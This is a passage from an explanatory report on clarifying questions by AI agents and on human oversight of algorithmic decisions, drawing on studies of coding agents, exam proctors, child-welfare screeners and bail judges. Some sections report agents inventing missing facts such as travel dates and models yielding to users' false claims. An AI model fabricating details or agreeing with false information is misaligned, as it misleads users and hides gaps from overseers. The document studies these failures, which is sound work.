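The simulated users in that study supplied the missing facts whether or not the model asked. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether coding agents would ask for missing facts. They took 500 reports of software problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and used a language model to remove details such as error messages. A simulated user answered the agents' questions using only the full report.

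When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, all six models solved more problems than they did from the shortened reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its success rate with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. The researchers then gave agents either a full or a shortened report at random and let them decide whether to ask:

| Model and instruction | Didn't ask about a shortened report | Asked about a full report |
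|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, with either instruction | 100% | 0% |

Llama asked nearly every time and Qwen never did, so their behaviour revealed little about whether facts were missing. Yet the gaps should have been easy to notice, because the shortened reports had fewer technical details than the incomplete reports that real programmers write. Some agents also solved shortened problems without asking, and the researchers suspect that these agents had seen the solutions in training. If so, asking would help more on new problems than it did in the experiment.

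Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each had 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information and could use a tool to ask the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent can sometimes succeed despite a gap, so the ideal figure may be below 100 per cent. But when GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 to 50 per cent of the way through the work, by which time a wrong assumption could already have affected many steps.

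Agents can also make up missing information, which hides the gap. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which agents tended to invent missing details when they used tools. An agent that books flights might make up a travel date, and the booking system would accept it.

### Tell useful questions from needless ones

An agent that asks more often is not necessarily better at asking. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or scheduling drivers, and removed facts that would change the best plan. They also included similarly worded facts that did not affect it. For example, a nurse's day off might change the rota, but her preferred break time might not.

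When facts were missing, the initial plans of four leading models were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. When the models had all the facts, the range was 5 to 28 per cent. The models were only slightly better at uncovering facts that mattered (39 to 52 per cent) than facts that didn't (32 to 41 per cent).

*CONTRA* (2026) measures two kinds of error in programming tasks separately: asking needless questions and missing important ones. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are important, and recall is the share of important questions that it asks. When simply prompted to ask, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 59 per cent but a recall of only 15 per cent, so it asked few needless questions but missed most of the important ones. GPT-5-mini with an older questioning method had a recall of 37 per cent and a precision of 14 per cent, so about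 six in seven of its questions were unnecessary. The paper's own method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. It raised GPT-5.5's recall to 37 per cent, so the model still missed most of the important questions, and lowered its precision to 50 per cent.

Training can change this behaviour. Developers usually reward a language model for its next response, and a complete answer often looks more helpful than a question. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead simulated the next few turns of a conversation and rewarded each response according to how the conversation went. The reward combined task success with a rating of how well the model engaged the user, minus a penalty for length. A question could then earn a higher reward than an immediate answer if the user's reply led to a better result.

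A study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant compared a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a further-trained version of it. The trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent, and people finished 10.4 per cent faster. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well than training it. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over".

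The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification of 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it also asked about 28 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4o. Which model is better depends on how often users' requests are ambiguous. The table applies the costs from the export button to these rates, with 18 minutes for each ambiguous request that the model answers without asking and 5 minutes for each question:

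| Share of requests that are ambiguous | Minutes lost per 100 requests with GPT-4o | Minutes lost per 100 requests with CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 236 |
| 50% | 811 | 626 |

The costs are invented, and the rates might differ for coding. But a developer who tested only ambiguous requests would choose CollabLLM even for users whose requests are nearly always clear.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train models separately on when to ask and what to ask. In their experiments, prompting made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to recover the missing fact. The training rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model gives to the correct answer. Another reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The training requires examples with known answers, which are easier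 to collect for factual questions than for a user's preferences.

Many gaps in an AI agent's information become visible only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses programming and database tasks in which the agent discovers missing, ambiguous or contradictory information as it proceeds. The score combines precision and recall, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved its judgement of when to ask, which suggests that training could correct some of the failures in current agents.

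### Questions people can't answer and answers that are wrong

A question about an important fact is wasted if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Deepseek-v2 often asked about code details that the person reporting a problem would not know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked what the software should do and how it was failing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) likewise found that users could answer questions about behaviour they could observe, but not about the software's internal state. An agent could ask the user of the sales page whether the file should open in a spreadsheet program, and work out the character encoding itself.

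Several questions also disrupt the user more if they arrive one at a time. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Coder tended to put its questions into a single message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked one, waited for the reply and only then identified what else it needed. A single message takes longer to read but interrupts the user's work only once. Separate questions make sense when the answer to one determines whether the next is necessary.

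A good question helps only if the agent uses the reply. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder ask which files needed changing, get the answer and then search the code for those files anyway. *SWE-Clar* (2026) scores agents separately on whether they learn the client's requirements and whether their software works, which makes it easier to see where a project went wrong.

The opposite failure is to accept a false answer. Language models tend to agree with users (sycophancy). *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) cites a study in which models went along with false medical information up to 100 per cent of the time when users insisted on it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the answer the user proposes. On short factual questions, the proposed answer had almost all of the influence. This is a problem for clarifying questions, because they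 invite the user to propose an answer.

How much an agent should trust a reply therefore depends on what the agent asked. If the user says she wants the whole sales table, the agent can take her word for it. If she says the accountant's software accepts a certain file format, the agent should check the manual or try a test file if possible. If the evidence contradicts her, the agent should show it to her and ask again. *XYEval* (2026) tests a harder case, in which a user gives plausible but mistaken advice about how to solve a problem. The agent then has to work out what the user misunderstands and argue for a better solution.

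### When a coding agent pauses in practice

Most of these experiments used simulated users, who are always available and usually cooperative. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions.

Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 per cent of its stops. Another 33 per cent were for missing information or access, such as test results and passwords, and 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A further 11 per cent were for approval before an action. If other coding agents are similar, a designer who thinks only about ambiguous wording will overlook most of the reasons to ask.

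Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that it responds to difficulty, but doesn't show that it stops at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect the figures. Claude also categorized the stops and interruptions itself, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

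The interruptions may be more useful for finding questions the agent should have asked. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. New users interrupted in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, although experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. People can interrupt only when they notice a problem, so these figures leave out wrong assumptions that nobody caught.

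A company could review a sample of the times its agent interrupted a user and check whether the agent had any sign that the fact was missing, whether the user could have supplied it earlier, and how much work the delay wasted. This would give the company actual losses to use in the expected-loss rule. If users keep supplying the same fact, the company should store it where the agent can find it.

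## Set up the final human check

Some wrong assumptions get past both the agent and the user during the work, so many organisations add a last step in which a person accepts or rejects the result. Suppose the coding agent finishes the export button and asks the user to approve it. If she sees only a message that the button works, she has nothing to check it against. Her review adds context only when she exports a file and opens it in the accountant's software, where she may discover that the format is wrong.

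To do this, she needs evidence beyond the model's output, in this case the accountant's software. She needs time to try it and enough skill to notice a missing column. She also needs the authority to refuse, which she may not have in practice if her manager has promised the button by noon.

The effect of a check depends on what share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects and what share of correct outputs she rejects. If she rejects 10 per cent of each, her review is no better than rejecting one output in ten at random. Most organisations don't know either rate, because they don't know which outputs were wrong. One way to find out is to plant some errors.

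### Fabricated cheating alerts in an English exam

Duolingo runs a remote online English exam. An AI model analyses how long test takers hold down each key and how long they pause between keystrokes. It raises an alert if the rhythm suggests that someone is copying text from another source. A trained proctor then makes the final decision after watching a recording of the session, which provides evidence that the typing model doesn't use.

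In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested these proctors by attaching fabricated alerts to 170 real sessions in which the model had raised no alert and proctors had found no misconduct. The test takers already had their certified scores, so the experiment could not affect their results. Proctors received the sessions among their ordinary work and did not know that any alerts were false. They rejected an estimated 50 per cent of the fabricated alerts and upheld the rest.

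That was in January and February 2025. In March, Duolingo changed the instructions:

| | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for in the video | Irregular typing, unusual body movements, irregular eye movements | Unusual body movements, irregular eye movements, an external resource |
| What to do if nothing looks suspicious | Not stated | Do not uphold the alert |

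In July the researchers repeated the experiment with 170 different sessions, and the rejection rate rose to 71 per cent.

It makes sense to remove irregular typing from the list because the model had supposedly raised the alert over the typing, and a proctor who treated it as further support would be counting the same evidence twice. Proctors using the revised list look for things the typing model can't detect, such as a phone beside the keyboard.

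The results varied with the test taker's nationality:

| Test takers | Fabricated alerts rejected, original instructions | Fabricated alerts rejected, revised instructions | Test takers in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western (American, Canadian and French) | 68% | 87% | 25 and 30 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | 28 and 17 |
| Indian | 40% | 58% | 15 and 19 |

In the first round, proctors upheld about four in five of the fabricated alerts against Chinese test takers and about one in three against Western test takers. The model can't have caused this gap, because it raised none of the alerts. Of the three groups, only Chinese test takers had a statistically significant rise in rejections between rounds. In the second round, the difference between Chinese and Western test takers was no longer significant, but the difference between Indian and Western test takers was. That round included only 17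 Chinese test takers, so the analysis could have missed a considerable gap.

Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may contribute to these differences, but the study did not test this explanation. About 70 per cent of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe, while many of the test takers were Chinese or Indian.

It is also uncertain how much of the overall improvement came from the new instructions. The two rounds used different sessions, several months apart, and the exam had changed in between. The typing model gave both sets similar scores on average, which makes it less likely that one set looked more suspicious. But proctors could have become more careful for other reasons. A stronger test would give the new instructions to a random half of the proctors and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

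Real false alerts may also be harder to reject than fabricated ones. For the fabricated alerts, the researchers chose sessions in which the model had detected nothing. A real false alert arises when an honest person types unusually, perhaps while hesitating and looking around the room, and that person may also look suspicious on video.

### What stricter instructions cost

A proctor who demands more evidence will clear more honest people but may also clear more cheats. Belzak and colleagues therefore examined operational alerts (those the model had actually raised) from before and after the instructions changed. Proctors rejected 9 per cent of these alerts under the original instructions and 13 per cent under the revised ones.

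Suppose 10,000 honest people take the exam. The model's estimated false-alert rate is about 1 per cent, so it would raise 100 false alerts. The table applies the experiment's rejection rates to those 100 alerts, and the operational rates to a separate batch of 200 alerts:

| | No review | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld, out of 100 false alerts | 100 | 50 | 29 |
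| Rejected, out of 200 operational alerts | 0 | 18 | 26 |

The revised instructions would save 21 more honest people from a wrong decision. They would also lead proctors to reject eight more operational alerts, and nobody knows how many of those alerts involved cheating.

The revised instructions may not have caused proctors to miss any more cheating. Suppose 36 of the 200 operational alerts were false, and proctors rejected them at the same rates as the fabricated ones. They would have rejected 18 under the original instructions and about 26 under the revised ones, which matches the observed numbers even if they rejected no correct alerts. But if all 200 alerts were correct, proctors missed eight more cases of cheating under the revised instructions. To find out which scenario is closer to the truth, Duolingo would need sessions in which it knew that someone had copied text. Belzak and colleagues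 propose using simulated or confirmed cases.

### When a fault made the scores wrong

A technical fault once produced false risk scores for live reports of child abuse, which nobody could ethically do on purpose. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which of these reports to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", although a worker can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

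After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled so in error.

Workers also caught many cases in which the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

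The workers could do this because they had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

A later version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, is more cautious because the fault did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, workers were more likely to investigate those displayed with too low a score, and those families were also more likely to receive services. The underestimated cases were therefore probably riskier than their correct scores indicated. This is good evidence that workers used information other than the score, but it doesn't show that they noticed the score was wrong.

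The later version also separates two forms of automation bias. An error of omission occurs when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An error of commission occurs when a person acts on a false alarm. The workers largely avoided errors of omission, but they appeared more likely to investigate when the tool wrongly displayed the mandatory label, and those investigations led to services less often. There were only 41 such cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

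The approval rule may have contributed to these errors, since a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label but not to follow it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a related effect among bail judges, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. These results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges expect from a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. A designer should therefore look at what happens to reviewers who reject a recommendation, as well as whether the rules allow them to reject it.

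The workers also reduced the tool's effect on racial disparities. If the tool alone had chosen the same overall share of cases to investigate, it would have selected 66 per cent of those involving Black children and 51 per cent of the rest. The workers selected 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of nine percentage points instead of 15, though the gap had also been nine points before the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the other factors workers considered, since they found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than for the other.

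### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

The hotline study compares workers' responses to right and wrong scores, but it does not establish that they made better decisions than a correctly functioning tool would have made alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares the decisions of 62 bail judges in a large American city with those an algorithm would have made alone, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020.

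The judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

A strict judge usually has fewer released defendants who commit misconduct, simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, and 17 per cent of those commit misconduct. If the rate would have been 14 per cent had she released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores, her overrides have added three percentage points to the misconduct rate.

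The second figure is hard to obtain because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant below that score had been released.

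They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Around 69 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, although this estimate is imprecise. A more advanced algorithm would have outperformed 95 per cent of the judges.

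A difference in the judges' aims, such as wanting to prevent violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates, is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the analysis with violent offences only, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were also similar within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge.

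The judges' working conditions may explain some of it. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. They had full authority to override, but little time and few ways to learn more about the defendant. The hotline workers, who had heard the caller and could search the records, were in a better position to add context.

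### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into higher-skill and lower-skill groups to find out what distinguished the successful ones. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as the charge and criminal record. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The higher-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, which suggests they were adding useful private information. The lower-skill judges did worse than their model, so whatever they were adding made their decisions less accurate.

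A survey of 28 of the judges gives some idea of what this information was. When deciding whether to require money for release, the higher-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. This fits court records, in which the higher-skill judges more often ordered conditions related to drugs and alcohol, or supervision before trial. The lower-skill judges more often required money, though the report did not show what the defendant could afford.

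The lower-skill judges also relied on poor clues. They were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. And they reacted strongly to unrelated events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the higher-skill judges' rate hardly changed.

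This evidence is weaker than the comparison with the algorithm. Fewer than half of the judges answered the survey, and their stated reasons may differ from their actual ones. The estimates for individual judges were also too noisy to reliably assign each judge to a group. Years of experience did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be in the higher-skill group, but the data do not show why.

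A court could use these findings without identifying its best judges. It could add a question about drug treatment to the interview that produces the report, then test whether the answer improves the algorithm. It could also require judges to name the fact behind each override, so that they give a reason someone can check, such as "Defendant starts a treatment programme on Monday", rather than an impression such as "seems unreliable". This extra step may also discourage justified overrides by making them slower, so the court would have to watch for that.

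### Approval requests from coding agents

A bail judge may decide a few dozen cases in a shift, but a coding agent can ask for permission many times an hour, such as before it edits a file, installs a package or runs a command. After a long series of harmless requests, people may start approving new ones without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in a 2026 post on Claude Code's automatic approval mode that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. If 98 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 98 per cent. The important rate is the share of harmful requests that users refuse. A company could measure it as Duolingo did, by planting harmful-looking requests in a test environment where they could do no damage.

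Users can give each request more attention when there are fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 50 minutes, which few users will spend. If the company lets the agent read files and run tests freely inside an isolated copy of the project, perhaps ten requests remain, such as those to delete data or send something outside the company. The user can then spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

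The request also has to describe the action in terms the user can judge. She may not understand a long command, in which case she can only trust it or refuse it. If the request reads "This will email the customer file to an outside address", she can apply what she knows about the company's privacy rules. The agent's description could be wrong, so software outside the agent should identify the address and the file from the command itself.

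Users can supervise an agent without approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, possibly because they now watch for signs of trouble instead of checking routine steps. That works for mistakes they can undo, but not for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

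These rules cover competence and authority directly but leave evidence and time largely to the organisation. They set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two people are less likely than one to miss an error through carelessness, but they may make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred image.

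High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and detecting cheating in tests at educational institutions. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

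Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to relying on rules of this kind. He argues that people usually can't perform the oversight that such policies expect. The policies then do harm, because a government can point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm, and the overseer may take the blame when it fails. In the case of the bail judges, for example, a city could say that a judge reviews every recommendation, even though most of the judges' overrides made the results worse.

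Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review the case.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share much of this criticism but don't take a side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide. They warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up tasks. Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and forget that the combination has weaknesses of its own. For example, a proctor may suspect an honest test taker only because of an alert.

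They propose regulating the whole system, starting with a clear statement of the person's role. That could be correcting errors, adapting a decision to an unusual situation, keeping the system working when part of it fails, slowing a process down, protecting people's dignity or taking responsibility. These roles have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors needs outside evidence and time. Someone who explains a refusal to a loan applicant needs to understand the reasons and be able to talk to the applicant, but may not need the power to change the decision. If a bank gives both jobs to one employee but allows only enough time for the explanations, the employee will treat applicants courteously but catch few errors.

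A 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows why an overseer needs more than a general instruction to oversee. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. A person who sees one application at a time may be unable to detect such a pattern, just as the doctors who reviewed individual patients did not make up for the health algorithm's wrong target. Someone who can see many decisions together would have to look for it.

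Before adopting a system, an agency could gather the evidence that Green wants by testing reviewers with planted errors. It could take closed cases, insert the kinds of errors it fears most and mix the cases into the reviewers' ordinary work, as Belzak and colleagues did. It would also need to include correct outputs, so that reviewers could not score well by rejecting everything. If reviewers missed too many errors, the agency could change the instructions or the evidence available to them and test again, or decide not to use the system.

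## Give people the information they need from the AI

Some of the evidence a reviewer needs can come from the AI system itself. In the knee-injury example, the physician learned from the system that her patient had diabetes, which is a fact about the case. She may also need facts about the model, such as whether it receives her notes from today's visit, how uncertain it is, and where it tends to fail. A model trained on thousands of past cases may also use a pattern that she has never noticed but could learn.

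| What the system supplies | Example | When the person needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the case | The patient has diabetes | While she is deciding |
| A fact about the model | It does not receive today's notes | Before she first uses it, and whenever it changes |
| A pattern | A flickering face suggests that a video is fake | During training, with examples |

The physician can check the diabetes in the patient's record within seconds. A pattern takes longer to learn, because she has to see enough examples to know when it holds. If she never learns it, she has to rely on the model's prediction, and people often use predictions poorly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the available information about each of the deepfake videos described earlier people's judgements contained. The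 model's predictions contained about 65 per cent of it, and unaided people's judgements about 15 per cent. The judgements of people who saw the predictions contained only about 30 per cent, so these people left more than half of the information in the predictions unused. A short lesson on flickering faces might have helped some of them, but the experiment did not include one.

### What pathologists asked about a model

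Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, they wanted to know at the start what the model was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what the pathologists called its "point of view". They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion, including the colleague's standards and how well those fit their own.

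A model's tendencies come largely from the people who labelled its training data. Two competent pathologists can grade the same borderline slide differently. If the labellers usually chose the higher grade when they were unsure, the model will tend to do the same. Pathologists who know this can give less weight to the model's high grades on borderline slides, which makes them less likely to change a correct lower grade to match.

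A model's design objective affects how much a positive result means. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 slides contain cancer. One model, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags 98 of the 100 and also 180 healthy slides. Another, tuned to avoid false alarms, flags 85 of the 100 and only 9 healthy slides. The chance that a flagged slide contains cancer is 35 per cent with the first model and 90 per cent with the second. A pathologist who sees only the word "cancer" on the screen can't tell which chance applies.

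The interviews show what pathologists wanted to know, but not whether knowing it would have improved their diagnoses. Some evidence from another task suggests it might. In demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, telling people which features an algorithm used cut their error by 25 per cent.

Developers can also learn from preparing these answers. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues describe how writing training materials for an assistant that helps to grade prostate cancer changed a team's understanding of what users needed. Developers who write the introduction to a model early still have time to act on what they learn, for example that nobody on the team can define a "high risk" label.

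### A risk score for child-protection teams

Child-protection agencies have tested what happens when people receive a prediction while making real decisions. In one of the largest counties in Colorado, teams of about six workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30 per cent. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial there for 17 months from November 2020, with 4,681 children. The team could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households. For the other households, the same screen showed no score.

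The score reflects the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. The model calculates it from several hundred facts, mainly the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score mostly summarized facts scattered across records.

The team heard the full allegation first, and then one member read out the scores. The screen displayed the highest score in the household most prominently, but did not show why a score was high or low. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

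Before the trial began, the workers knew the model's inputs and what it predicted, and they had helped to design the tool. Their training included cases in which the score should not decide whether to investigate. A child with no history would get a low score, but the law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A child with a long history would get a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. The pathologists asked for much the same information. All the teams in the trial had it, though, so the trial can't show how much it contributed.

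The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, combining six measures, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference in the index between children the agency placed in foster care during the trial and children it did not.

| | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
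|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
| Children among the 1% with the most harm | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | 11.1% | below 0.05 |

The paper's abstract gives a 29 per cent fall in child injuries. The main table, which covers all the children, gives a fall of 21 per cent, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. All six measures fell, but none significantly at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst-affected 1 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the score reduced harm to children, but much weaker evidence of how large the reduction was.

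### What the teams did with the score

When teams could see the score, they chose differently among children with similar scores. The total number of investigations stayed about the same, and so did the share of high-scoring children they investigated. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but whom the team did not investigate later had harm nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was 0.1, although the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.070).

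Grimon and Mills think the score let workers concentrate on what was new in the allegation instead of piecing together a family's history. To test this, they searched the notes that teams typed during their discussions. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039).

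Because the researchers assigned access at random, the score probably did change the notes. But they chose the word lists with the tool's design in mind, and other lists might have given a different result. The notes also vary widely in detail, and a team that types "prior" has not necessarily understood the family's past any better. In a broader test, the researchers used a statistical model to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had access to the score. Its AUC was about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, so the discussions changed only slightly. The evidence that teams made better choices comes from injuries and hospital visits, and it is stronger than the evidence about how they made those choices.

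Two other findings fit the explanation. First, the reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the child had recently been in hospital. A summary of the family's history would save the most effort in such cases. Second, for 11 per cent of the children whose teams should have had the score, the tool was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to use it. Those children fared about as well as the comparison group, which suggests that trying to open the tool was not enough to reduce harm. The researchers still can't rule out that any number on the screen, high or low, would have reminded teams to think about family history.

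The score may also have corrected a bias. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the score, the two rates were similar. The sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

The Colorado agency kept its model's information narrow, whereas developers often try to give a model every available fact. It did so partly for practical reasons and partly to remind workers that they had something to add. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the design limited the overlap between the score and the workers' main evidence, the allegation. The drawback is that a model that could read the allegation might be more accurate alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated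 the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this did no better than the teams with the score, although the estimate is too imprecise to separate the two.

### The same kind of score in other agencies

A second randomised trial had different results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some of the supervisors' case files included a risk score. The score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children with the highest predicted risk, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

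Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, took advantage of a technical limitation in a large western county, where teams could see the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones. They analyzed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so she is not neutral, but the results are modest.

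| | Grimon and Mills | Baron and colleagues | Haim and Vaithianathan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need scrutiny | Teams deciding whether to investigate |
| Children with high scores | As many investigations, better chosen | More placements and services | No clear change |
| Children with low scores | Fewer investigations of Black children | Little change | Slightly fewer investigations |

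Unlike the Colorado teams, the supervisors in Northampton seem to have used the score directly, by doing more for the children it ranked highest. The two groups were making different decisions. A Colorado team has to judge whether a new allegation meets the legal standard, which past records can't settle. A ranking by risk is more directly useful to a supervisor who has to divide limited attention among many cases.

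The outcomes are also hard to compare. More foster care is a benefit only if the children needed it. Fewer later reports are encouraging, but the number may fall simply because the agency has moved children out of the home. In Colorado, repeat reports fell by a statistically insignificant 5 per cent while the hospital records improved, which suggests that repeat reports are a poor measure of harm.

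The effects in the western county were strongest in the first months and then faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that organisational routines and workers' discretion limited the score's influence. An agency that measures the effect of a new display only in its first few weeks may therefore overestimate the lasting benefit.

### Explain what the person does not already know

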